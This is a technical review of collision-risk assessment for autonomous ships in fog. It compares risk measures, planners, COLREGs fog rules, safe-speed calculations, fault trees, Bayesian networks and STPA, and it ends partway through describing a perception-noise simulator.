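Suppose a ship in fog has two options. Manoeuvre A holds course and speed, with a 1% chance of a catastrophic collision. Manoeuvre B turns towards the shore, with a 20% chance of a moderate grounding. Otherwise nothing happens. (No real ship should accept such probabilities, but they keep the arithmetic simple.)

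| Measure | A | B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2.56 | 3.2 | A |
| Probability of a loss above 10 | 1% | 20% | A |
| Probability of a loss above 50 | 1% | 0% | B |
| Mean loss in the worst 5% of cases | 51.2 | 16 | B |

The last measure, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), is the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. For A, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 1% with a loss of 256 and another 4% with no loss, so its CVaR is 51.2. As *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) explains, CVaR approaches the worst case as the fraction shrinks and equals the expected loss when the fraction is 100%. B is better by this measure for any fraction below 16%.

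*Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that a limit on CVaR is stricter than the corresponding limit on probability. If the mean loss in the worst 5% of cases is at most 50, the chance of losing more than 50 is at most 5%. The reverse does not hold, since A has only a 1% chance of losing more than 50 but a CVaR above 50.

CVaR seems the better measure for a ship that could kill people, but it depends heavily on rare events. If the chance of a catastrophic collision were 0.3% instead of 1%, A's CVaR would drop to 15.4 and A would again be the better option. Few ships have enough accident data to distinguish the two probabilities.

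### A planner that trades distance against hazard

Kaya and colleagues estimate the probability of an accident with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked factors, each with a table of probabilities. Given the known values, the network calculates the probabilities of the other factors. It covers two hazardous events, collision and grounding, and takes five inputs: distance to shore, depth, DCPA, whether a target is on a collision course, and whether own ship is on course to run aground.

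The path planner is a version of RRT*, which grows a tree of possible paths from own ship's position. It picks random points, connects each to the tree, and reconnects branches whenever that lowers their cost. The cost of a path is

J = α·D + (1 − α)·β·B,

where D is its length, B adds up the accident probabilities along it, and β puts the two on a comparable scale. With α = 1 the planner looks only for the shortest path, and with α = 0 only for the least hazardous one. B contains no consequences, so by the paper's own definition the planner minimises probability, not risk.

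The simulated scenario had fixed and moving obstacles, and the planner replanned every 10 seconds. The team ran 50 trials for each of five values of α:

| α | Mean path length | Mean accident probability | Highest accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 141.6 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.3 | 118.1 | 0.041 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 115.0 | 0.054 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 111.4 | 0.094 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 109.0 | 0.154 | 0.51 |

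Lowering α from 0.9 to 0.3 reduces the mean probability by 73% and lengthens the path by 8%, but the worst run hardly improves. Only α = 0.1 removed the bad runs, and its path was 30% longer than at 0.9. Anyone choosing α by the mean would miss this, just as anyone judging by the expected loss would miss the catastrophic collision in the example above.

A probability of zero means only that the five inputs showed no hazard along the path, which could still have been unsafe. The network can account for equipment reliability, but the team entered no evidence for it, so a failing radar would not change the result. The abstract reports an improvement over navigation by lidar or vision alone, but the results only compare different values of α.

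### A planner with a risk limit

Gezer and colleagues, largely the same team, add consequences. Their network returns a probability for each severity level, separately for collision and grounding. The software multiplies these by the weights in the severity table, adds them up and divides by 256, which gives a risk index r_h between 0 and 1 for each event. It then combines the two:

r = 1 − (1 − r_collision)·(1 − r_grounding)

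The index measures expected loss, so A would score better than B in the earlier example (0.010 against 0.0125). The paper names CVaR as a possible replacement.

The planner gives each stretch of path a penalty based on its length, the risk index accumulated along it and the amount of turning. With the chosen settings, a metre at an index of 0.01 counts as much as ten metres at zero, and a 45° turn counts as much as 75 m of risk-free path. The planner also rejects any stretch where the index exceeds 0.15 at a sampled point, which helps catch short dangerous passages that a low average would hide. But it samples at most three points per stretch, so it can miss a peak between them.

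Taken literally, the limit of 0.15 would allow a 15% chance of a catastrophic collision if no other harm were possible. Gezer and colleagues warn that they set the network's weights by judgement and did not calibrate it to accident data, so its values can only be used to compare one place with another. Staying within the limit therefore does not yet show that a voyage is acceptably safe.

The test simulated an entry into Kristiansund harbour in Norway, through a narrow passage with shallows on both sides. Own ship had the dimensions of the 36-metre research vessel Gunnerus and moved at 3 m/s. For each point on a possible path, the planner calculated when own ship would arrive and where the other vessels would be at that time. As another vessel moved through the area, three successive plans took different routes.

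Each risk calculation took about 0.19 milliseconds. The planner had 16.7 seconds to finish a plan, the time own ship needs to cover 50 m. That allows about 88,000 calculations and a tree of about 1,640 points, so the planner is fast enough for this case. The study provides no evidence that it is safer than another planner, because it includes no comparison and reports no collision rates.

The study lists seven inputs: DCPA, TCPA, relative velocity, distance to shore, depth, traffic density and whether own ship is heading for the ground. None of them describes sensor quality. The software sorts DCPA into five bins in steps of 20 m, and the safest bin covers everything above 80 m. If the estimated passing distance is 90 m with a standard deviation of 50 m, the planner puts the encounter in the safest bin, although there is about a 7% chance that the true distance is below 20 m, in the most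 dangerous bin. Entering a probability for each bin would correct this without a new planner.

Two other omissions matter in fog. The planner does not apply the COLREGs, so it may pass a vessel on the forbidden side. It also assumes a constant speed, so it cannot slow down, which is the most obvious response to poor visibility.

### Counting the manoeuvres that remain

An autonomous ship also needs a criterion for when to act. In *Collision risk measure for triggering evasive actions of maritime autonomous surface ships*, Huang and van Gelder (2020) define risk as the percentage of own ship's reachable manoeuvres that would end in a collision, so at 100% the ship can no longer avoid one. They found that alarms based on DCPA and TCPA can sound too late, and that ignoring the limits of a ship's manoeuvrability underestimates the risk. Adding another vessel never lowers their measure, whereas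 the network of Gezer and colleagues uses only the encounter with the smallest DCPA.

This measure can take account of sensor error. When the target in the crossing example is 1,000 m away and the required distance is 300 m, courses spanning 62° would bring own ship too close. If own ship can choose any course within 90° of its heading, these make up 34% of its options. Allowing for errors of 100 m in position and 1 m/s in velocity raises the figure to 59%, even though the target is in the same place. Huang and van Gelder also count changes of speed, which this simplified calculation leaves out.

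### Safe speed and ships out of sight

Rule 6 of the COLREGs requires every vessel to keep to a speed at which it can take effective action and stop within an appropriate distance. A ship with working radar must also consider the limits of the equipment and the range scale in use, and interference from waves and weather. Britannia P&I's *Rule 6 Poster* (2024) reproduces the list, which includes the possibility that radar will not detect small vessels or ice "at an adequate range". Radar can therefore justify a higher speed in fog only with respect to objects it can detect.

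Rule 19 covers vessels that are not in sight of one another in or near restricted visibility, which may come from fog, mist, snow, heavy rain, sandstorms or similar causes. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 369 (M+F)* (2024), the official British guidance, stresses that there is no stand-on vessel under this rule. A ship that detects another by radar alone must work out whether a risk of collision or a close-quarters situation is developing, and if so act in ample time. So far as possible, it must avoid:

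- turning to port for a vessel forward of the beam, unless it is overtaking that vessel;
- turning towards a vessel abeam or further aft.

An autonomous ship must slow to the minimum speed at which it can hold its course if it hears a fog signal apparently ahead of the beam, or cannot avoid a close-quarters situation with a vessel there, unless it has established that no risk of collision exists. It must stop if necessary, and its engines must be ready for immediate manoeuvre throughout.

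Software that encodes only the crossing and head-on rules will behave wrongly in fog. Normally, a ship crossing from the port bow would have to give way while own ship at first held its course and speed, but under Rule 19 both must act. The crossing rule applies only when one vessel can see the other, so own ship may be under that rule with a nearby ferry and under Rule 19 with a tanker behind a fog bank.

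A camera failure can produce the same change in clear weather. If a remotely operated vessel loses all its external cameras, its operator can no longer use sight and may apply Rule 19, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency. Other ships can still see the vessel and may expect it to stand on. It is doubtful that Rule 19 applies, since a broken camera is not obviously a cause similar to fog. The safest response is probably an early manoeuvre that is acceptable under both Rule 19 and the rules for ships in sight of one another, and large enough for the other ship to notice.

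### How far a ship must detect to stop

The distance a ship needs to stop has two parts:

s = v·T + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, a is the deceleration, and T is the time needed to establish a track, decide and get the propeller to respond. The second part follows from v² = 2as, which Zhang and colleagues also use for the braking allowance in their safety layer.

Assume that a large ship slows at 0.04 m/s² and that T is 60 seconds. At 8 m/s it travels 480 m before it begins to slow and another 800 m before it stops, 1,280 m in all. Turning the formula round gives the highest speed for a given detection range. If the object is itself approaching, it also covers ground while own ship reacts and brakes:

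| Reliable detection range | Highest speed, stationary object | Highest speed, object approaching at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 10.5 m/s | 7.8 m/s |
| 1,000 m | 6.9 m/s | 4.3 m/s |
| 500 m | 4.4 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 250 m | 2.7 m/s | 0.5 m/s |

The range in the first column has to be the distance at which the sensors reliably pick up the hardest-to-detect object likely to be there, such as a wooden boat. That distance is hard to infer from a radar's ability to track tankers at 18 km. Noise also lowers the safe speed because the tracker needs more scans to settle, which lengthens T. With a range of 1,000 m and a stationary object, doubling T to two minutes cuts the safe speed from 6.9 to 5.4 m/s.

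The formula is a rough guide, because a ship can often turn away in less distance than it needs to stop, and below a certain speed the rudder no longer holds the course. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency says no procedure can define safe speed as an absolute figure. For an autonomous ship, a speed limit recalculated as detection range changes still seems better than a fixed speed for fog.

A ship's speed can be unsafe even when its sensors have detected the other vessel. In 2016 the ferry Petunia Seaways collided with the historic motor launch Peggotty in dense fog on the Humber, and the launch was lost. The ferry's radar had detected the launch, but the crew did not plot it effectively, and investigators judged the ferry's speed excessive.

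### Slowing down, keeping clear, handing over and stopping

The IMO's code for autonomous ships, published in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), requires designers to plan for such conditions. It uses the term operational envelope for the conditions in which the ship can operate safely. If one system leaves its own design limits but the ship as a whole stays within the envelope, the ship is in a degraded state and may continue. If the ship leaves the envelope, it must enter a predefined fallback state. A ship that loses its cameras in open water might be in a degraded state, while one that also loses radar in a busy strait might have to enter a fallback state. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* gives 1 January 2032 as the expected date for a mandatory version of the code.

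Slowing down is usually the best first step, because it shortens the stopping distance and leaves more time for every other option. It works best when done early. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated encounter with ten other boats, an existing safety layer reduced thrust at first but found no usable correction from 2.7 seconds onwards, and own ship collided with one of them at 3.9 seconds. With the new layer, which moderated thrust and turned to starboard from the first tenth of a second, own ship passed the same boat at 2.25 m. This is a single scenario with two-metre boats, but starting early matters even more for a large ship.

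Wider margins have little downside in open water, where the ship only has to make a larger turn. In a channel, they may leave no permitted course, so the ship has to slow down as well.

Handing over to a person takes time that a ship at close range may not have. In the crossing example, the distance between the vessels shrinks by about 640 m in one minute. Under the IMO code, the person should have ample time and enough information to understand the situation, and the override should work immediately and independently of the system it replaces. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that one remote operator may supervise several vessels over delayed or degraded links. In fog, that operator also sees the same blank camera image as the software, whereas officers on the bridge can look and listen for themselves.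 A handover to shore is therefore more useful when the software has misjudged a situation than when fog has hidden it.

Stopping is the last option, and it also needs a plan because a stopped ship can drift onto a shoal. The code therefore requires a risk assessment for each fallback state, and may require more than one fallback state to be available. A large ship bound for a narrow channel probably needs to slow down well before the entrance, while it can still turn back or wait outside.

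### When the risk estimate is confidently wrong

A risk estimate can be low because the water is safe or because the sensors have missed a hazard. A ship that relies on such an estimate may therefore be least cautious when its sensors are performing worst.

An empty radar screen is weaker evidence of clear water when rain reduces detection. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a small boat is in the area ahead, and the radar shows nothing. If the radar would detect the boat 90% of the time, the chance that one is there is about 0.5%. If heavy rain has cut detection to 30%, the chance is about 3.6%, roughly seven times as high. A planner that treats an empty screen as empty water sets the chance to zero in both cases. Calculating the chance requires a realistic detection probability for the current weather, which may not be available on board.

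For tracked vessels, the safety layer of Zhang and colleagues is a partial safeguard because it widens the margin when measurements differ from the filter's predictions by more than expected. It would probably miss a constant error, such as one caused by a misaligned antenna or a steady delay. Comparing the radar with AIS, or with the charted position of a fixed beacon, can reveal such errors, but neither comparison will detect a wooden boat that has no transponder.

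The planner of Gezer and colleagues stores the probabilities behind each risk value, so an operator can see whether collision or grounding made a route look dangerous. This helps to find mistakes in the model. The stored probabilities would not reveal a faulty sensor whose readings look normal, and the network does not represent the uncertainty in its tables.

The objection is strong against using a low estimate of risk as permission to keep going. It is much weaker if the estimate can only add caution, for example by reducing speed below a ceiling already set by detection range. The IMO code supports this more cautious use, since it calls for independent layers of protection and for attention to events that affect several systems at once. But the ceiling also depends on an estimate, that of detection range. If the software's estimated detection range for a small boat is 1,000 m when the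 true range is 250 m, it will permit 6.9 m/s, although avoiding even a stationary boat requires a limit of 2.7 m/s.

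## Finding weak components with a fault tree

How well a ship copes with fog or a failed sensor depends largely on which sensors, computers and signals its designers chose to fit, and which of them they duplicated. A fault tree supports these choices by using the failure probabilities of components to calculate the probability that the whole system fails. *Risk-informed collision avoidance system design for maritime autonomous surface ships* (Lee, Theotokatos and colleagues, 2023) presents a fault tree for a 75-metre cargo ship on coastal routes.

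The cargo ship sails at 12.4 knots and avoids collisions without human help. It operates autonomously for 730 hours, about a month, before any repairs.

### From rules to components

Lee and colleagues base their design on the COLREGs and Chapter V of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which lists the navigation equipment that ships must carry. They turn each duty into a function, then choose components that can perform it. Rule 6 of the COLREGs, for example, requires a safe speed, so the system must be able to work out that speed and keep to it.

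| Main system | Source of the duty | Function | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | COLREGs Rule 5 | Keep a lookout at medium range | Lidar, four day-and-night thermal cameras |
| Situation awareness | COLREGs Rule 7 | Scan at long range | Radar, AIS |
| Situation awareness | SOLAS Regulation 19 | Measure depth, hear sound signals | Echo sounder, microphone |
| Decision making | SOLAS Regulation 15 | Assess the risk and choose a manoeuvre | Two computers, each with AI software |
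| Intention communication | COLREGs Rules 20–28 | Show lights and shapes | Up to ten navigation lights, four LCD panels |
| Action execution | COLREGs Rule 19 | Have the engines ready to manoeuvre | Propulsion and steering |

The shapes are the daytime equivalent of navigation lights. Conventional ships hoist black balls, cones and similar objects, but this ship would show them on its panels. The full design also includes satellite positioning, an inertial navigation system, two electronic chart displays, weather and current sensors, a loudspeaker and two radio links. Some of the equipment is compulsory. Other equipment, such as lidar, is not mentioned in the rules but helps the ship keep a proper lookout.

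### Gates and minimal cut sets

The top of the tree is the event the designers want to prevent, here the failure of the collision avoidance system. Logic gates connect it to the component failures at the bottom. An OR gate passes on a failure if any of its inputs fails, and an AND gate only if all of them fail.

The top gate is an OR gate, so the whole system counts as failed if any one of the four main systems fails. Lower in the tree, AND gates join components that can replace each other, such as radar and AIS, or satellite positioning and inertial navigation. The lidar backs up the cameras in the same way, but an all-round view needs all four cameras, so losing the lidar and any one camera disables medium-range sensing. The echo sounder, the microphone and each navigation light have no substitute, so they sit under OR gates.

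A minimal cut set is a combination of component failures that together bring down the system, but are not enough if any one of those components still works. The echo sounder forms a minimal cut set by itself, and the lidar forms one with each camera. Every minimal cut set in this tree contains one or two components.

### The arithmetic for one month

The mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average operating time from one failure to the next. If a component's failure rate is constant, the rate equals 1/MTBF, and the probability of a failure within time t is

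P = 1 − exp(−t/MTBF).

According to the formula, 63% of components with an MTBF of 30,000 hours fail before reaching 30,000 hours.

For independent components with failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, an OR gate gives 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… and an AND gate gives p₁·p₂…. Lee and colleagues took most of their MTBF values from manufacturers. With t = 730 hours, the values lead to these results:

| Equipment | MTBF | Calculation | Probability of failure |
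|---|---|---|---|
| One navigation light | 30,000 h | 1 − exp(−730/30,000) | 2.4% |
| Ten lights, all necessary | 30,000 h each | 1 − exp(−10 × 730/30,000) | 21.6% |
| One echo sounder | 20,000 h | 1 − exp(−730/20,000) | 3.6% |
| Two echo sounders, one necessary | 20,000 h each | 0.0358² | 0.13% |
| Two computers with software, one necessary | Hardware 100,000 h, software 40,000 h | [1 − exp(−730/100,000 − 730/40,000)]² | 0.064% |

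A navigation light is more reliable than an echo sounder, but a ship that needs ten working lights is about six times as likely to have a light fail as to have its echo sounder fail. Adding a second echo sounder makes it about 28 times less likely that the ship will have none working.

### Four combinations of weather and light

The probability that the whole system fails depends on which equipment the ship needs at the time:

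| Conditions | Navigation lights | Shape panels | Wind and visibility sensors | System failure in 730 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good weather, day | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | 11% |
| Good weather, night | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | 28% |
| Bad weather, day | Needed | Needed | Needed | 32% |
| Bad weather, night | Needed | Not needed | Needed | 29% |

Darkness raises the probability from 11% to 28% because the ship then needs its ten lights. Bad weather at night adds only about one percentage point, from two extra instruments that could break. Bad weather by day is the worst case because the ship must show both lights and shapes.

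These percentages are much higher than the probability of a collision. Lee and colleagues count a single failed stern light as a failure of the whole system, although other ships could still see the vessel on radar. They also assume a month without repairs, which seems pessimistic for a coastal ship. An 800-mile voyage, the longest they consider, takes about 65 hours at 12.4 knots. If technicians tested and repaired everything at each port, the same calculation would give a failure probability of about 3% per voyage in bad weather by day.

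A comparison with accident statistics does not confirm the results either. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.26 collisions a year for conventional ships, or about 2% a month, and note that their improved design has a failure probability of the same order. For a single ship, that rate would mean a collision about every four years, so the estimate presumably covers all the traffic in an area. The similarity is therefore probably a coincidence.

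### Which components matter most

Importance measures rank components by their effect on the whole system. The study uses three:

- **Birnbaum importance** is the probability of system failure if the component has failed, minus the probability if it works. It depends on the component's place in the tree and on the other components, but not on its own reliability.
- **Criticality importance** is the Birnbaum importance multiplied by the component's failure probability and divided by that of the system. It is the probability that the component has failed and made the difference, given that the system has failed.
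- **Fussell–Vesely importance** is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the component has failed, given that the system has failed.

The last two give almost the same values here. The next table shows some of the published results for bad weather by day.

| Component | Probability of failure | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo sounder | 3.6% | 1.00 | 9.5% |
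| Each navigation light | 2.4% | 1.00 | 6.4% |
| Propulsion and steering | 1.7% | 1.00 | 4.6% |
| Current profiler | 0.3% | 1.00 | 0.9% |
| Lidar | 1.2% | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Inertial navigation | 4.5% | 0.016 | 0.2% |
| Radar | 0.8% | 0.007 | 0.02% |

The inertial navigation system is the least reliable component on the list, but it matters little because satellite positioning can replace it. The Birnbaum values of 1.00 are approximations. The exact value for the echo sounder is about 0.71, because in the other 29% of cases something else would have disabled the system anyway. The paper's list of minimal cut sets for the original design gives the echo sounder a "probability of failure" of 9.5%, but this is its share of system failures. Its actual probability of failure is 3.6%.

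Radar ranks near the bottom because the tree treats AIS as a full replacement for it, although AIS cannot detect a wooden boat without a transponder. This flawed assumption makes the current profiler, which measures underwater currents, appear over 50 times as important as the radar. If radar had no substitute, its failure probability of 0.8% would make it the second most important component in the improved design, after propulsion and steering.

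### What redundancy achieves

Lee and colleagues then added a second copy of each component that was critical and fairly cheap: the echo sounder, microphone, loudspeaker, lights, panels, and the wind, visibility and current sensors. For bad weather by day, the results changed as follows:

| System | Original design | With added redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| Decision making | 0.06% | 0.06% |
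| Intention communication | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Action execution | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Whole system | 31.8% | 2.8% |

The probability of system failure fell by 91%. Propulsion and steering now account for 61% of the remaining probability, because their failure probability stayed at 1.7% while almost everything else improved. Their MTBF of about 42,000 hours already reflects a backup main engine, so adding machinery is unlikely to help much. Doubling that MTBF would reduce the probability of system failure to about 2.0%. Lee and colleagues suggest monitoring the machinery's condition or choosing a more reliable type of power plant.

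A single fault, such as a contaminated fuel supply, can also stop both engines. *Combined Fault Tree Analysis and Bayesian Network for Reliability Assessment* (2026), a study of marine engines, warns that links between machinery subsystems can make the damage from one fault much worse.

The ranking of components is less certain than it appears in the published tables, because all three importance measures use the same tree and the same MTBF values. Lee and colleagues argue that the study needs no sensitivity analysis at this stage because the measures agree, but they would still agree if those values were wrong. With an MTBF of 100,000 hours for each navigation light, for example, the original design's failure probability would fall from 32% to 19%. Such a change would alter the exact percentages but not the recommendation to duplicate cheap components that have no backup.

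### Why noise and fog are missing

In the tree, a sensor is either working or stopped. A radar with a course error of 12° counts as working, and so does a lidar that detects nothing beyond 50 m. Noise of any level therefore has no effect on the result as long as the sensor has power and produces data.

Lee and colleagues also assume that the MTBF does not depend on operating conditions. They give the lidar a 1.2% chance of failing in a month in both fog and clear air. They also keep the cameras' reliability the same, and accept the manufacturer's claim that the cameras produce high-resolution images even in fog, rain or snow. The bad-weather results therefore reflect the ship's need for more equipment rather than worse sensor performance.

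Shyshova, Jiang and Söffker (2025), in *Real-Time Controlled Safety Metric for Use in Autonomous Systems of Safety Relevance*, replace the two states with a curve. For each type of sensor and weather, the curve gives the probability of detecting an object at a given distance. They combine the curves for lidar, radar and camera and read off the distance at which the detection probability is still 90%:

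| Weather | Distance at 90% detection | Share of clear-weather distance | Highest safe speed for a 110-metre river ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 452 m | 100% | 6.4 m/s |
| Rain | 270 m | 60% | 5.9 m/s |
| Fog | 221 m | 49% | 5.1 m/s |

All three sensors work throughout, so a fault tree would show no change. The distances are rough because Shyshova and colleagues read their data off graphs in earlier publications. They also combine the sensors by multiplying the three detection probabilities, which treats the sensors' errors as independent even in fog.

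### When two sensors fail together

The benefit of redundancy depends heavily on independence. The tree puts the probability that the lidar and a given camera both fail within 730 hours at 1.2% × 3.5%, or 0.043%. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of fog thick enough to blind both of them during the month. The probability of losing both becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00043 ≈ 1.04%,

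about 24 times as high. Almost all of the risk now comes from the shared cause, so buying a better lidar or camera of the same kind would hardly reduce it. On many coasts, the chance of dense fog in a given month is probably well above 1%.

Identical spares can also share a power supply, a software bug or an installation mistake. Engineers often allow for this by assuming that a fixed fraction of failures, called β, affects both copies at once. With β at 10%, the probability that both echo sounders fail rises from 0.13% to 0.46%. If the same fraction applied to all the components that Lee and colleagues duplicated, the improved system would fail with a probability of about 6%. Redundancy would then reduce the probability of system failure by about 80% instead of 91%.

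Dependence has the opposite effect where the ship needs every component, because it makes losing at least one of them less likely. If all ten navigation lights always failed together, the probability of losing any of them would be 2.4%, rather than the 21.6% calculated for independent failures. This may explain some of the results cited in *Reliability Modeling of Fault Propagation in Software-Hardware Coupled Intelligent Ship Systems* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), where models that allowed for dependent faults gave higher estimates of reliability. Assuming independence may therefore make the original design look less reliable than it is and the improved design look more reliable, so it probably exaggerates the benefit of redundancy.

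### How often does AI software fail?

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the least certain number in the tree is the AI software's MTBF of 40,000 hours, which comes from a 2013 fault tree for an autonomous underwater vehicle. They also assume that the two copies of the software fail independently, which reduces the calculated probability of losing both to 0.03%.

The assumption that the two copies of the software fail independently is hard to defend. Luo and colleagues explain that software fails mainly because of design flaws and coding errors rather than wear, and that even correct software can contribute to an accident if its input is poor. Two identical copies that receive the same noisy radar data will probably make the same mistake. If they always failed together, the software's failure probability would be 1.8% and the improved system's would be about 4.5%. Software would then overtake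 propulsion as the largest contributor. The finding that propulsion dominates therefore depends on an assumption about software that has little evidence to support it.

One response is to set a target failure rate. Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, assign failure rates to the critical components of a self-driving car so that the total stays within 100 failures per billion hours. Lee and colleagues' figure for one copy of the software is equivalent to 25,000 failures per billion hours, 250 times that limit. The two figures are compatible because Lee and colleagues estimate a failure rate, while Dai and Kantarci set a limit. A developer who sets such a limit still has to show that the software meets it.

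Others object to measuring software failures per hour. Software that misjudges a certain kind of encounter fails when the ship meets that encounter, however many hours it has been running. Suppose a ship meets 1,000 vessels a month and its software mishandles one encounter in 10,000. The chance of at least one mistake in a month is 9.5%, or 1.0% in quiet water with 100 encounters a month. An MTBF of 40,000 hours would give 1.8% in both cases. A failure probability per encounter, measured separately for different kinds of traffic and weather, seems more useful than a rate per hour.

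Wrong decisions matter at least as much as broken equipment. According to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, in a fault tree of 513 reported collisions, violations of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor. An autonomous ship could commit the same violations even with every component working. The only event in Lee and colleagues' tree that could cover such a mistake is "AI software failure".

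### Bayesian networks

Bayesian networks, which Kaya and colleagues and Gezer and colleagues use to estimate risk during the voyage, can represent both partial degradation and shared causes. A factor can have several states, such as normal, degraded and failed. The probability of any complete combination of states is

p(x₁, …, x_D) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(x_D | parents of x_D),

where the parents of a factor are those that directly influence it.

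Suppose there is fog 10% of the time. In clear air, the lidar misses a nearby boat 2% of the time and the camera 4%. In fog, these figures rise to 60% and 50%. With fog as a parent of both sensors, the probability that both miss the boat is

0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.04 ≈ 3.1%.

Averaged over the weather, the probability of failing to detect the boat is 7.8% for the lidar and 8.6% for the camera. An AND gate would multiply these averages, giving a probability of only 0.7% that both sensors fail. The network can also be used to infer the weather from the failures. If both sensors fail to detect the boat, the probability of fog is 98%.

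Designers can also use Bayesian networks. *Risk assessment of maritime autonomous surface ships collisions* starts from a fault tree and converts it into a Bayesian network because the causes of a collision influence one another. Kupjetz, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Structural Durability and System Reliability, uses the ship's architecture of cameras, radar, sensor fusion and charts to work out how AI perception can fail. He then links these failures through a network to the risk for the whole ship.

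Luo and colleagues also model how faults spread over time. They draw a Petri net, a diagram of how one event triggers the next, and then convert it into a Bayesian network that covers successive points in time. This network can represent a fault that spreads from software to hardware. For example, if the software gets the ship's heading wrong and keeps sending rudder commands, the rudder motor may overheat and burn out. A fault tree that treats the software and motor as independent cannot show this.

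The drawback of a Bayesian network is the amount of data it needs. A factor with three parents, each with three states, needs a separate set of probabilities for each of the 27 combinations. Data on failures of autonomous ships are scarce, so most of these probabilities would have to come from expert judgement. *Risk assessment of maritime autonomous surface ships collisions* uses fuzzy theory, which works with imprecise judgements, to make up for the lack of historical data. So although a Bayesian network describes fog and noise better than a fault tree does, its result may be no more accurate.

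### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe commands instead of broken parts. It covers accidents in which every component does what its designers intended but the combination is dangerous. The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as injuries, and the hazards that can lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with the commands that each controller gives and the feedback it receives.
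3. Look for unsafe control actions. A command can be missing, wrong, too early or too late, or last too long or stop too soon.
4. Work out scenarios that explain why each unsafe action could occur or why a command might not take effect.

*STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship* (2025) applies STPA to a ship in a degraded state, as the IMO code defines it. The study identifies 31 unsafe control actions and 92 loss scenarios, 17 of which concern sensors. One unsafe action is failing to switch on the backup propulsion when the main propulsion stops, so that the ship drifts into dense traffic or towards shallow water. A simple fault tree would count the backup engine as available because nothing is wrong with it.

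The method can also describe bad information in more detail. *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* (2023) applies STPA to the software that detects obstacles for an autonomous ship, and lists ten unsafe ways of passing on obstacle information. For example, the information can be too late, incomplete, or inconsistent. Inconsistent information, where the software detects an object at one moment and misses it at another, is a typical result of sensor noise.

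The obstacle detection study used both STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how each component could fail. FMEA identified unstable algorithms and inadequate sensor coverage, which STPA had missed, while STPA identified the incomplete and inconsistent data. This contradicts the claim by STPA's supporters, repeated in *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship*, that STPA finds every accident scenario that traditional methods find, and more, with less time and effort. This is only one case study, but it suggests that a designer should use both methods.

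STPA does not produce probabilities, so it cannot show whether a second radar would improve safety more than a second echo sounder. Its results also depend on the experts who draw the control structure, and it can miss events that none of them thought of. *Mitigating Unsafe Control Actions in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Farokhi, Basnet and Valdez Banda, 2025) aims to make the analysis easier to trace by building it into the engineering model of the ship's systems. This should help designers update the analysis when they change a component, but it does not identify events that the experts missed.

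Combining the methods does not remove the shortage of data. *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* merges its findings into a Bayesian network that includes degraded performance in bad weather, but leaves the probabilities blank because there was too little data. Thieme, Utne and Haugen, in *Assessing Ship Risk Model Applicability to Marine Autonomous Surface Ships*, reviewed 64 earlier models of collision and grounding risk and found none that designers could use directly for autonomous ships. They conclude that new models need to emphasize software, control algorithms and the interaction with human operators.

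For now, a fault tree is most useful for finding hardware that has no backup, such as the single echo sounder. It is a poor basis for choosing between sensors that must work in fog. The fault tree ranked the echo sounder and the navigation lights highest, partly because it counts a radar as working even when it misses a small boat. A doctoral thesis from Istanbul Technical University, *A holistic approach to risk assessment for maritime autonomous ship operations* (2026), combines expert judgements in a Bayesian network and lists sensor reliability among the main ways to improve safety, along with cybersecurity, automation design and training.

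## Setting accuracy requirements for perception

In a fault tree, a radar counts as working whether its position errors are 5 m or 500 m. Designers also need to know how large those errors can become before the ship is no longer safe enough. They can find this limit by converting the safety goal into a permitted share of bad encounters, and then simulating encounters with increasing sensor error until the proportion of bad ones exceeds that share.

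### From a safety goal to a permitted share

Suppose an owner accepts one collision from crossing encounters in 200 years of service, and the ship has to give way in 500 such encounters a year. If a pass inside a chosen minimum distance has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a collision, the ship can make five of these close passes a year, or 1% of those 500 encounters.

These numbers are invented. For a real ship, the one-in-1,000 ratio would be the hardest to establish, because it requires records of close passes as well as collisions. If the ratio were one in 100, the permitted share would drop to 0.1%.

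The designer needs a closed-loop simulation for the second step because no simple formula describes the feedback between measurements and manoeuvres. A sensor error changes the ship's manoeuvre, which changes the next measurement, and the planner may then correct the error or make it worse.

### Two encounters with growing noise

Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) built such a simulator in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*. Three of the four authors work for DNV, one of the classification societies that write technical rules for ships and check that ships meet them.

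At each time step, the simulator goes through the following sequence:

1. It takes the target's true state and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the detections.
2. A tracker smooths the noisy detections. If the target drops out for a while, the tracker predicts its path.
3. A simplified predictive controller assesses the risk and chooses a route.
4. A steering system follows that route, and a model of a ferry's motion calculates where own ship ends up.

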